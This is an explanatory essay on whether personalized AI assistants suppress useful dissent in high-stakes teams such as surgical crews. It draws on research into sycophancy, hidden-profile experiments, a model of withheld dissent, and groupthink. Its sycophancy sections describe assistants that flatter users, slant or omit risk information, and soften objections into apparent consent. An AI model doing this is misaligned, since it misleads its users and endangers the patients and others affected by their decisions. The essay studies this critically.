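# Personalized AI assistants and productive disagreement in high-stakes teams

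## What is the worry about personal AI assistants in teams?

In surgical crews, cockpit crews and groups of intelligence analysts, one person's mistake can kill people or mislead a government. Training and checklists give some protection, and so do team members who notice each other's mistakes and point them out. Members can now also consult AI assistants, which are chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions in ordinary language). Many of these assistants keep a record of their users. The worry is that an assistant with such a record will tend to confirm what its user already thinks, and that a team will be worse at catching errors if all its members have had their views confirmed before they meet.

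In an invented case, a surgeon plans to remove part of a 74-year-old man's bowel by keyhole surgery. This means inflating the abdomen with gas and tilting the patient head-down for several hours, which strains the heart. The anesthetist has read the notes, doubts the patient's heart can take the strain, and would rather postpone until the patient has had an ultrasound scan. The patient told a nurse that he fainted at home last week, but the nurse has not told anyone. The evening before the team's 7:30 briefing, each of the three describes the case to a personal AI assistant.

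The surgeon's assistant has stored, from months of conversations, that its user favors keyhole surgery and thinks hospitals cancel operations too readily. Its answer emphasizes the faster recovery and describes the heart as something to monitor. The nurse's assistant has stored that its user thinks highly of this surgeon, and its answer suggests that the doctors will have taken the fainting into account. The anesthetist's assistant has stored that its user is cautious, but also new to the department and uncomfortable with open conflict. Its answer could support the anesthetist's doubt and help put it into words, or it could give reasons not to raise it. The next morning, the briefing takes two minutes, nobody objects, and the operation goes ahead. It is hard to know whether the assistants contributed to the silence, because people already kept quiet in front of surgeons before chatbots existed.

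### Personalization, sycophancy and dissent

A personalized assistant is an AI assistant whose answers depend on stored or inferred facts about one user, such as views, role and past conversations. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, explain that many systems personalize answers without retraining the underlying model for each user. When a question comes in, the software gathers saved memories, custom instructions and earlier conversations and gives them to the model with the question. This text about the user is the user profile. All three assistants in the example could therefore run on the same model and differ only in a page or so of text, so their answers would depend heavily on what that text includes. Staiman and Zhou advise users to check whether the system is treating a past opinion as fact.

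Gârbacea (2026) defends personalization in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that a model trained on averaged preferences suits nobody very well. Gârbacea holds that tone, length, format and technical level should vary from user to user, while factual accuracy and safety-critical information should be the same for everyone, and value-laden topics need safeguards. By this standard, an assistant may give the surgeon short answers in surgical vocabulary, but it should report the same risk to the patient's heart to all three team members. However, Gârbacea also counts emphasis among the things an assistant may safely adapt, because its effects fall mainly on the user. That isn't true in a team, where mentioning the heart risk in the ninth line of an answer instead of the first may determine whether anyone raises it at the briefing.

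Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user more than the facts warrant; Cheng (2025) defines it similarly. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that studies have measured different things under that name: agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's conduct in a quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user has framed a problem. The last is closest to the surgeon's case, because a surgeon who asks how to do the keyhole operation safely has already decided to do it.

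Because agreement is sometimes correct, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction or qualification. Applying this definition requires judging the claim before the answer, and the paper labels claims as valid, partly valid, refuted, unsupported, contested, a matter of values, or impossible to verify. The surgeon's plan is probably contested, so an assistant that sets out the case for and against it has responded appropriately, even if the surgeon is pleased with the answer.

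Disagreement is productive when it brings out information or objections that a team can use to correct an error. Much disagreement does not do this, and even the team research that *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) cites in favor of conflict about the task finds benefits only under the right conditions. In the example, the anesthetist needed only to ask aloud whether anyone knew of recent heart trouble. The nurse would then have had an obvious moment to mention the fainting.

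Speaking up means voicing a safety concern or doubt to others, especially someone senior. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a paper on cancer wards, adds the demanding condition that the speaker persists until there is a clear resolution. Withholding means privately disagreeing while publicly going along.

### Three things "less disagreement" can mean

Suppose that briefings in a hospital become quieter after the staff start using personal AI assistants. Team members may be arriving with the same opinion and have nothing to object to. They may differ as much as before but voice fewer objections. Or they may object as often as ever while their colleagues heed fewer of the objections.

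An observer at the briefing could not tell the first two cases apart, even with a transcript, but they call for different remedies. Training in speaking up might help an anesthetist who is withholding a doubt, but it would not help one whose assistant has already talked them out of it. A decrease in private disagreement is not always bad, either. If all three assistants had accurately explained the danger to the heart and all three members had been persuaded to postpone, the team would have disagreed less and made a better decision.

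Ignored objections are an old problem in these professions. Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, note that health workers who are aware of a problem often say nothing, or speak up and get no response. In a case from *Ethics in the operating room* that closely resembles the invented one, an anesthesiologist asked that a 70-year-old cancer patient be operated on at a table with invasive monitoring because the case was complicated. The surgeon answered, "who are you to decide". In January 1982, the copilot of Air Florida Flight 90 pointed out abnormal engine readings to the captain at least five times before the aircraft left the runway, but never opposed the decision to continue. The crash killed 74 of the 79 people on board.

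An objection can also be hard to classify as voiced or withheld if it is made in a way that nobody notices. *Silence, power and communication in the operating room* counts quiet or hesitant speech as a form of silence, along with saying nothing and not answering a colleague's question.

### The argument as a chain

Different writers have put forward different parts of the worry. Laid end to end, the parts make four claims:

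1. Personalization makes assistants agree with their users more.
2. That agreement makes users harder to correct.
3. The team then voices or heeds fewer objections.
4. Those objections would have caught errors.

Staiman and Zhou worry mainly about the individual user. They fear that an assistant will go beyond matching its user's preferred style and start choosing evidence, caveats and counterarguments to fit how the user already sees the issue. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) consider the effect on teams. Microsoft workers who use AI tools predicted that as AI grows more agreeable, ordinary disagreement from a colleague might come to feel rude. Choudhuri and colleagues leave this as an open question. Even Gârbacea concedes that "productive disagreement and collective deliberation diminish" if personalized systems come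 to mediate all access to information, though this concerns whole societies rather than small teams.

Any step in this argument could be wrong. An assistant's answer carries information as well as agreement, so a surgeon who reads a slanted paragraph about the heart may still be better informed, and easier to correct, than one who reads nothing. Some objections are also mistaken and delay the patient's care. Kim, Nishino and colleagues (2024), in *What inhibits “speaking up” for patient safety among healthcare workers?*, acknowledge that holding back a concern can be beneficial in some situations. Finally, the third claim may not follow from the second. If an assistant that agrees with the surgeon makes the surgeon more stubborn, one that agrees with a doubtful anesthetist should have the same effect, and the two may well argue more.

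### Routes from the assistant to the team

The assistants could affect how much people speak up in the briefing in at least five ways. Some could lead people to speak up less, and others could lead them to speak up more.

The route most people have in mind is hardening, in which an assistant confirms each member's existing view. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, a trade article about executives, describes how this might happen to a senior person. Leaders like to test a decision in private before they announce it. An agreeable chatbot can take their initial preference, add supporting arguments, remove inconsistencies and return a polished recommendation. The surgeon would then arrive with a tidier case than the evening before and ready answers to most objections the anesthetist might raise.

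Assistants could also make the members' views converge. An assistant may have a lean, meaning an inclination toward one of several defensible options regardless of what its user thinks. If the hospital buys one product and that product leans toward going ahead, all three members get the same opinion and may mistake it for three separate ones. Heavy personalization would weaken this effect, since the answers would differ where the users' views did. Gârbacea makes a version of this point in describing homogenized opinion as the opposite risk to the filter bubble. The form of the answers could add to the effect. Wang and Kuang (2026) argue in *Beyond One User and One Model* that teams tend to agree quickly when an AI gives them something clean and well organized.

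With substitution, a member asks the assistant instead of a colleague. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* that asking a colleague for help means admitting that one needs it and owing a favor, while asking a chatbot privately does neither. Substitution can cause problems even when the assistant isn't sycophantic. The nurse might once have asked the anesthetist whether the patient's faint last week was anything to worry about. If the nurse asks the assistant instead, the anesthetist never learns that the patient fainted, even if the assistant's answer is good.

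Smoothing happens when an assistant softens the wording of an objection. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) describes how AI-mediated communication changes the way a message sounds by augmenting, rewriting or generating the text. For example, an anesthetist types "I don't think we should do this without a scan", and the assistant suggests "Happy to proceed, though an updated scan might add some value". A busy surgeon will read the second version as consent. But a gentler message is sometimes more effective. Participants in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) thought that conceding a point would feel less like giving in to pressure if a non-judgmental AI had made the request.

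A personal assistant could help a team by encouraging a member who has doubts to voice them. The same agreeableness that makes the surgeon more certain could encourage the anesthetist to speak, and so could an assistant that was simply right about the cardiology. Wang and Kuang go further and propose that the system itself routinely raise disagreements, so that no member risks the others' disapproval. This differs from giving three people private assistants. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) also distinguishes an AI that raises disagreements itself from three other arrangements: a person passes on what an AI produced, a person discloses only selected parts of it, or an AI rewords a person's message.

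The routes lead to different expectations about the briefing:

| Route | Private differences | Objections voiced | Objections heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Same or wider | Could rise or fall | Fewer |
| Convergence | Fewer | Fewer | Few left to heed |
| Substitution | Same, but colleagues don't hear of them | Fewer | Few left to heed |
| Smoothing | Same | As many, in weaker words | Fewer if the point gets lost, more if tact helps |
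| Encouragement | Same or wider | More | Depends on who is listening |

Only hardening depends on all four claims in the chain. Convergence and substitution could suppress disagreement in a team even if its assistants never flattered anyone, so evidence that personalization adds little sycophancy would not rule out these two problems.

### Why these teams are the hard cases

Rank is the most obvious reason people stay silent. In the model Okuyama and colleagues use, a person who has noticed a problem weighs whether speaking is safe and whether it will do any good. A steep difference in rank makes speaking seem both riskier and less useful. *Reframing workplace safety, wellbeing, and performance among operating room nurses* describes nurses who fear that surgeons will dismiss their concerns or take them as challenges to authority, although nurses are often well placed to see trouble early.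 Their decision is so finely balanced that a small nudge from an assistant could tip it either way. Silence also occurs among equals, who can fall into groupthink, Irving Janis's name for the poor decisions that follow when a group's wish for unanimity overrides critical appraisal.

Time is also short, though how short varies by team. A surgical briefing lasts a few minutes, which favors whoever arrives with the most fully prepared argument. During take-off, a crew has seconds and cannot consult a chatbot, so a personal assistant could affect the pilots' decisions mainly through what they read and decided beforehand. Intelligence analysts may work on a judgment for days with an assistant open the whole time, so they are probably the most exposed of the three groups to its influence.

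A missed objection matters so much in these settings because errors, though rare, do serious harm. A hospital could lose much of its productive disagreement and go years without a death that anyone could trace to the loss, so counting disasters would be a slow and unreliable way to test whether the worry is justified.

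## How does disagreement catch errors?

Disasters are too rare to provide useful statistics, but we can still identify three ways that disagreement helps a team catch errors before it makes a decision. Members who are right can outvote one who is wrong. A single member can stop a mistake by pointing it out, whatever the others think. An argument can also bring out facts that individual members know and would otherwise not have shared. These mechanisms differ enough that an AI assistant could weaken one without affecting the others.

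### Outvoting a mistake

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. Suppose the members are equally accurate, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's error does not make another's more likely. Then the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If members are right less than half the time, a larger group does worse.

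If three team members are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases, which reduces the error rate from 20% to 10.4% without any member becoming more accurate.

If all three team members copy their answer from one source that is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time. The same happens if only two of them share that source, because those two always agree and so always form the majority.

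| | Majority is right | Members disagree | All three are wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 89.6% | 48% | 0.8% |
| Two members share a source | 80% | 32% | 4% |
| All three share a source | 80% | Never | 20% |

Surgical teams seldom vote, so the columns on disagreement probably matter more to them than the one on majorities. A unanimous team is right 98.5% of the time when errors are independent, which makes unanimity a good reason to go ahead, but only 80% of the time when everyone relies on one source. Members who don't realize they share a source will be far too confident, and they won't see the disagreement that might have made someone check again.

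Team members' errors are never fully independent. An omission in a patient's notes, for example, will mislead both the surgeon and the anesthetist who read them. But partial independence still helps. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, cite research by Hollenbeck and colleagues on team decisions. In that research, all else equal, members were more valuable as a unit when their recommendations were uncorrelated than when they were highly correlated.

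The theorem also leaves out discussion. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recalls Francis Galton's report of nearly 800 people who guessed an ox's weight at a livestock exhibition. Most guesses were well off, but the median came close to the true weight because the errors canceled out. People who can hear each other's guesses influence one another, and may converge on a shared answer that is no more accurate. Team members who talk before making up their minds can therefore lose some of their independence even if none of them uses a chatbot.

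If three assistants simply repeat their users' opinions back to them, those opinions remain as independent as they were before, so flattery alone doesn't correlate the users' errors. A bias shared by the assistants would correlate them, because the same AI model would lead team members to the same mistakes. Flattery is more likely to cause harm during discussion, when members need to be willing to change their minds.

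### Stopping a mistake single-handed

One person can stop an operation by asking the right question, without first persuading a majority. In a hypothetical team that always acts on a voiced objection, a colleague notices 90% of another member's errors and voices 80% of those they notice. This colleague stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the errors, and 28% reach the patient. If the colleague voices only 60% of the errors they notice, they stop 54% and 46% reach the patient. Speaking up less often lets about two-thirds more errors through, even though the colleague notices just as many.

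The team would also end up at 46% if the colleague still voiced 80% of what they noticed but the surgeon began ignoring a quarter of the objections they used to act on. The same would happen if an assistant reassured the colleague in advance, so that they noticed 67.5% of errors instead of 90%. Because the rates multiply, a team that is excellent at two steps can still miss many errors if it is weak at the third.

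Independence matters as much when one person's objection can stop an error as it does when a team votes. If two colleagues each independently miss or keep quiet about 28% of errors, only about 8% get past both. At 46% each, about 21% do. But if both keep quiet about the same errors, for instance because they defer to the same surgeon, the second colleague adds nothing.

Vetoes also have a drawback that this calculation leaves out, because people object to sound plans too. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 surgical plans contain a serious error, and the colleague stops 36 of those 50 (72%) but also objects to one in ten of the 950 sound plans. That makes 95 unnecessary objections and 36 useful ones, so a surgeon who thinks most objections are mistaken would be correct. It may still be worth hearing all of them if an unnecessary objection takes two minutes and a missed error results in a death.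 The balance is much less clear if each objection postpones an operation by a week.

### Bringing out what nobody has said

A vote or a veto helps only if somebody already suspects the right answer. Sometimes nobody does, because the facts that point to it are scattered among the team's members. Psychologists study this situation with the hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone.

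Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explain the idea with an example that transfers easily to an operating room. Suppose there are seven reasons to postpone an operation and four to go ahead, all equally good. All three team members know the four reasons to go ahead and one of the reasons to postpone. Each member also knows two more reasons to postpone that the others don't. Each therefore knows four reasons to operate and three to postpone, so the team would vote unanimously to operate. That would be the wrong decision, because together they know seven reasons to postpone and only four to go ahead.

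In an experiment by Stasser and Titus, university students in groups of four chose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. When every member read the full descriptions, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When the researchers divided A's good points among the members, two to each, and also divided up the rivals' bad points, only 18% of 38 groups chose A. This happened even though the researchers had warned participants that other group members might have information they lacked.

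Discussion tended to make the groups' judgment worse. In the groups whose members had all read material favoring candidate B, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. Stasser and Titus give two reasons. A fact is more likely to come up when four people know it than when only one does, and people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. In the invented case, the patient's fainting is less likely to come up for both reasons, because only the nurse knows about it and the nurse trusts the surgeon's plan.

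Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, and set up some groups so that half the members would favor B and half C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups whose information all pointed to B, a difference small enough to be chance. But the attempt to create disagreement largely failed. According to a later calculation, at most 15 of the 57 groups in the experiment had the intended mix of preferences.

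In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) got around this problem by assigning people to groups only after learning their preferences. Students in 135 groups of three chose a long-distance pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw only six attributes per candidate, which the researchers had selected to make the best candidate look slightly worse than the rest.

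Participants studied their sheets for 25 minutes, recorded a preference privately, and handed the sheets back. The groups then had to reach a unanimous decision, with no fixed time limit. The groups knew that one candidate was clearly the best given all the information.

| Situation before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
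| Preferences differed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Preferences differed, and one member was right | 42 | 62% |
| All three had the full information | 19 | 100% |

The second row is surprising because about a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate even though no member wanted that candidate at the start. Groups with any disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, against 15 minutes and 54% for groups that started out in agreement. While arguing about their own favorites, members mentioned facts that favored somebody else. Members of one group that started out in agreement exchanged no facts and stopped once they found that their preferences matched. An anesthetist who objects for a mistaken reason could therefore still help, if the argument goes on long enough for the nurse to mention the fainting.

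The difference between 7% and 26% comes from two successful groups versus twelve and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). The statistical evidence for the rise to 62% is much stronger, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not randomly assign people to prefer the best candidate. People who preferred that candidate despite misleading information may have been better judges or better at arguing, though they had been given no more facts than anyone else. Groups did equally well whether they split two to one or all three members preferred different candidates.

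Conditions in the laboratory were also more favorable to dissent than those in a hospital. The students had no ranks and no careers at stake, and the dissenters believed what they were arguing, unlike a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that disagreement only helps a group if someone expresses it.

Later work with people supports the general pattern, with some cautions. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 500 online chats in which small groups worked on a logic puzzle. When nobody had the right answer at the start, groups improved more if their starting answers differed. But having one correct member did not guarantee success. Fifty-six groups started with one correct member and three different answers. In 79% of these, the group's average final score was lower than the correct member's starting score, meaning that member had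 not persuaded everyone.

People don't always use the facts they hear, either. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) studied 145 online workers in 29 teams of five. Each team had five minutes of text chat to solve a fictional art theft. Each person had one clue that everybody saw and one private clue, and together the clues made the answer obvious. Individuals named the right culprit 66% of the time. A statistical model that combined each person's own clues with the same chat messages got 77% right. People gave too little weight to what their teammates told them, especially when many messages were coming in.

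### How much silence a team can absorb

The calculations so far have treated an objection as a single event. In a longer discussion, silence can reinforce itself because members who hear no objections have less reason to reconsider, and those who go along with the majority may come to believe its view. Mansuri and colleagues have built a mathematical model of this process to explain when a correct minority can win over a mistaken majority.

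In the model, each member holds a private belief and makes a public statement, each of which is either right or wrong. In every round, members look at what their peers last stated. Members who agree with the majority of those statements say what they believe. A member who disagrees states their own belief with probability 1 − *c*. With probability *c*, the member withholds it and states the majority's answer instead, and then comes to believe that answer with probability *a*.

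Each member who has stated a belief may then reconsider it, with probability *ρ* times the share of visible statements that disagree with it. A member who reconsiders settles on the right answer with probability *r*.

Now imagine a few members who are right among many who are wrong. In each round, this minority loses a fraction *ca* of its members, who go along with the majority and then adopt its view. The fraction 1 − *c* who speak up win converts at rate *ρr*, but some of them get talked out of their own correct view, at rate *ρ*(1 − *r*). The difference between these two rates is the net correction rate, *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1). In each round, the size of the minority is therefore multiplied by roughly

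1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows if this factor is greater than 1, which happens when the withholding rate is below a critical value:

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

In an example that Mansuri and colleagues plot, *ρ* is 1, *r* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.5, which gives *γ* = 0.6 and *c*\* = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If members withhold 40% of the time, the growth factor is 1 − 0.20 + 0.36 = 1.16, and the correct minority grows by about 16% in a round. If they withhold 70% of the time, the factor is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83, and the minority shrinks until it disappears. A fairly small increase in silence can thus stop a team just below the critical value from correcting its mistake.

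In this model, if people never come to believe what they said in order to fit in, *a* is zero and *c*\* is 1, so a correct minority can recover at any rate of withholding short of total silence. But disagreement helps only if people who reconsider are more likely to end up right than wrong. Otherwise *γ* is zero or less, and a correct minority can't grow even when everybody speaks freely.

The model can also illustrate what an agreeable assistant might do, although Mansuri and colleagues don't apply it to personal assistants. Suppose confirmation from an assistant made every member half as likely to reconsider, so that *ρ* fell from 1 to 0.5. Then *γ* would be 0.3 and the critical value would drop to about 0.38. A team that withheld 40% of the time would now have a growth factor of 0.98, and its correct minority would slowly shrink. Members would still object as often as before, but their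 objections would change fewer minds.

Mansuri and colleagues fitted the model to teams of language models, so its numbers are not estimates for people. They tested nine language models in teams of four or five on tasks with the clues divided among the members. To measure withholding, they compared what each model told its team with the answer it gave privately. Discussion helped less the further a team's withholding rate was above that team's critical value. This pattern held on their hidden-profile task and on two of three other problem sets, but the result on the third was unclear. When they forced every member to state the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. This intervention is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations are.

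People may well behave differently. Tak and colleagues found that groups of language models follow majorities more than human groups do, bring up less of the information that only one member has, and settle on an answer sooner. The model also includes members' answers but not the facts they know, so it underestimates how often a team recovers when a member shares a decisive clue. This omission is serious here because shared clues rescued many of the groups choosing a pilot. The threshold also exists only if each member sees at least three peers. A surgeon, an anesthetist and a nurse meeting alone see only two each, so the formula doesn't cover their briefing, though it could cover a fuller operating room crew. The general idea that the effect of silence depends on how readily members change their minds may still carry over to people.

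### What disagreement costs

Surveys of working teams mostly fail to show that teams that disagree more perform better, as they should if disagreement has these benefits. Researchers ask members how often they disagree about the work itself (task conflict) and how much personal friction there is (relationship conflict), then compare the answers with the team's performance.

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many such studies, have reached different conclusions about how task conflict relates to performance. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) reported a negative link, which later reviewers give as an average correlation of −0.23 across 25 studies. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) covered 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found an average correlation of almost zero (−0.01). The most recent, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun),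 again found a negative relationship on average, but it varied widely between settings.

All the studies that De Dreu and Weingart pooled measured existing conflict instead of creating it experimentally, so the data can't establish that conflict undermines teams. Poor performance could cause the conflict, because a team whose project is failing has more to argue about. *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, a news page from Yuan's business school, UIC Business, nonetheless presents their result as evidence that conflict undermines teams.

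The surveys also measure something broader than productive disagreement. Researchers typically ask how often people in the group disagree about the work, and a team might answer "often" because its members raise useful doubts or because they have the same quarrel every week. Task and relationship conflict tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.54 in De Dreu and Weingart's data, and task conflict did less harm where the two were less closely linked. De Wit and colleagues found more favorable results for task conflict in studies that measured financial performance or decision quality instead of overall performance. Catching errors is closer to decision quality than to overall performance.

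Still, the surveys give reason not to assume that more disagreement is generally better. De Dreu and Weingart found that conflict was more strongly associated with poor performance in complex work, such as projects and decision making, than in routine production. Many researchers had expected task conflict to help in complex work, which includes surgery and intelligence analysis. De Dreu and Weingart suggest that a little conflict makes people process information more carefully, while intense conflict takes up attention they need for the problem. They cite an experiment in which people who expected a hostile negotiation became less flexible and creative in their thinking, while people who expected a cooperative one did not.

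Disagreement also takes time. In the pilot experiment, it added almost 11 minutes to the discussion, several times the length of a typical surgical briefing. Hurrying a team also makes it worse at pooling facts. *Shared Information Bias*, a University of Kansas textbook chapter, reports that groups rely more on information everybody already has when they feel pressure to reach a conclusion, such as when time is short.

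A team of analysts with several days has time to argue at length and bring out scattered facts. A surgical team could do much of its arguing the day before, when postponing the operation is still easy. Pilots during take-off have time for little more than a veto, which works only if the pilot who notices the problem says so at once and the other acts on it.

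## What do groupthink research and red teaming show about dissent?

Unlike the students who chose a pilot, officials who have worked together for years often have reason to protect each other's feelings. The psychologist Irving Janis thought this could make them lose the advantages of deciding as a group. His idea, groupthink, has shaped how governments try to encourage dissent, although the evidence for it is much weaker than its fame suggests. US intelligence agencies already had formal tools for challenging a consensus when they misjudged Iraq's weapons in 2002, but didn't use them.

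### Janis's theory

Janis's *Groupthink* begins with a question President Kennedy asked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961: "How could we have been so stupid?" Kennedy's advisers were not stupid, so Janis looked at how they behaved as a group. He compared several fiascos, including the Bay of Pigs, Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis.

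Janis thought that members of a close group go easy on its plans, even in their own thinking, mainly because they want to believe in the group and what it is planning. He gave fear a smaller role, since he thought these members worry less than others about being punished for what they say. Groupthink of this kind removes private doubts, so training people to speak up would do little about it. Not all the historical cases fit this account. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a reanalysis by Clark McCauley, who concluded that the advisers on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam went along in public without being convinced in private.

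Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the conditions under which Janis expected groupthink. The group has to be cohesive, but that isn't enough. The risk increases if the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it lacks a methodical procedure, or its members share a background and ideology. Stress adds to the risk, especially when members see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's or recent failures have shaken their confidence.

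Janis listed eight symptoms:

| Symptom | One of Janis's examples |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | On hearing that the navy had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, the admiral at Pearl Harbor joked that they might be just off Honolulu |
| Explaining away warnings | After each setback in Vietnam, President Johnson's advisers agreed that slightly more bombing would work |
| Belief in the group's own morality | The same advisers treated civilian deaths as one item on a checklist for choosing targets, which Janis suspected made them feel justified |
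| Stereotypes of opponents | Kennedy's advisers assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack |
| Pressure on doubters | Johnson greeted a doubtful aide with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger opposed the Bay of Pigs plan in a memorandum, but in meetings raised only a few timid questions |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defense had very different assumptions about the invasion and never compared them |
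| Mindguards | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had decided and that he should not push his objections any further |

A mindguard is a group member who chooses to shield the leader and colleagues from information that might upset their confidence. Robert Kennedy did this by discouraging a critic. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did it by not passing on strong objections from three officials outside the group who had learned of the invasion plan. A personalized assistant that left unwelcome evidence out of its answers would have much the same effect, and its user would have even less chance of noticing.

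The president asked more skeptical questions than anyone else at the Bay of Pigs meetings. But he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt as soon as someone raised it, instead of asking who else shared it. At the most important meeting, he asked the members one by one for their vote but did not call on Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about.

Janis proposed nine remedies for groupthink. Leaders should ask every member to act as a critic, accept criticism themselves, and keep their own preferences quiet at the start. The organization should set several groups to work on the same question under different leaders. Members should discuss the problem with trusted colleagues elsewhere and report back, and outside experts should come to meetings and challenge the group. One member should play devil's advocate whenever the group weighs its options. The group should study a rival's warning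 signals at length, split into subgroups from time to time, and hold a "second-chance" meeting to discuss remaining doubts before it commits. Janis admitted that open criticism can prolong a debate when a crisis demands a quick answer and can leave people angry or dejected, and that outside groups make leaks more likely.

Janis's best evidence for his remedies is that Kennedy changed his procedures after the Bay of Pigs, and essentially the same people then handled the missile crisis well. But this is only one comparison, and the advisers had also just been through a humiliating failure. McCauley argued that the group lapsed even during the missile crisis, because it agreed very quickly on a military response and carefully debated only which kind.

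### How the theory has held up

Aldag and Fuller found more than 700 citations of Janis's work between January 1989 and June 1992. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) found fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in a quarter of a century. Rose (2011) judged in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* that researchers had still adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

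Most of the early support for groupthink came from case studies. But a researcher who looks for signs of groupthink in a famous disaster will probably find some, because most decisions involve some agreement and some neglected warnings. Esser and Lindoerfer analyzed the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found twice as many statements pointing to groupthink as against it, with the balance shifting further toward groupthink in the last 24 hours before launch. Aldag and Fuller object that the study had no comparison group, and that any group's members will sound more alike as they approach a decision. Researchers also sometimes disagree about whether a decision shows groupthink. One analyst found all eight symptoms in the American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, while a more systematic analysis found that the decision didn't fit the pattern.

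That more systematic analysis, by Tetlock and colleagues, covered ten historical decisions. Esser reports that it confirmed how Janis had classified his own cases. It also linked groupthink to faults in how the group was organized and run, but found no support for two of Janis's other conditions, cohesion and a stressful situation. Another study scored 19 international crises and found that the more defects there were in US leaders' decision-making, the worse the outcome was for American interests. This supports the last step in Janis's theory, that poor procedure leads to poor results, but it doesn't show that a desire for unanimity caused the poor procedure.

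In a laboratory test of the supposed conditions for groupthink, Flowers gave teams of undergraduates a personnel crisis at a school to solve. The teams consisted of either friends or strangers, and their leaders were trained either to press for their own solution or to invite views. Teams with leaders who invited views suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether members were friends made no difference.

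Most of the eleven laboratory studies that Esser reviewed are consistent with this account. Cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition, had weak effects or none. In three studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups did, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends. Directive leadership had more consistent effects. In an experiment by Leana, the leader's style was enough to make members withhold disagreement. Groups with directive leaders, who announced a preference early, discussed fewer solutions than groups whose leaders encouraged participation. They also tended to adopt the leader's solution, although their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with theirs.

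It is less clear that any of this leads to worse decisions. Turner and Pratkanis point out that few experiments have found the poor decisions that groupthink is supposed to cause, and that no study has confirmed the whole causal sequence from conditions to symptoms to defects in decision-making. Reviewers also disagree about an experiment by Callaway and Esser, who at first found no significant effects. When they regrouped the teams by how cohesive members said they felt, they found that highly cohesive teams without a good decision-making procedure had disagreed least and made the worst decisions. Esser counts this as some support for Janis, while Turner and Pratkanis list the experiment among those that found no harm. A result that appears only after regrouping the data is weak evidence, so Turner and Pratkanis are probably right to discount it.

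In an experiment by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, groups that were both cohesive and under threat made poor decisions. To create cohesion, the researchers gave members group labels and had them discuss what they had in common. To create threat, they told some that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. In a follow-up, groups under the same pressure made better decisions if they had been given an excuse for doing badly. Protecting the group's image may therefore contribute more to poor decisions than friendship does. But in the first experiment, groups with neither cohesion nor threat also made poor decisions, which Janis's theory doesn't explain.

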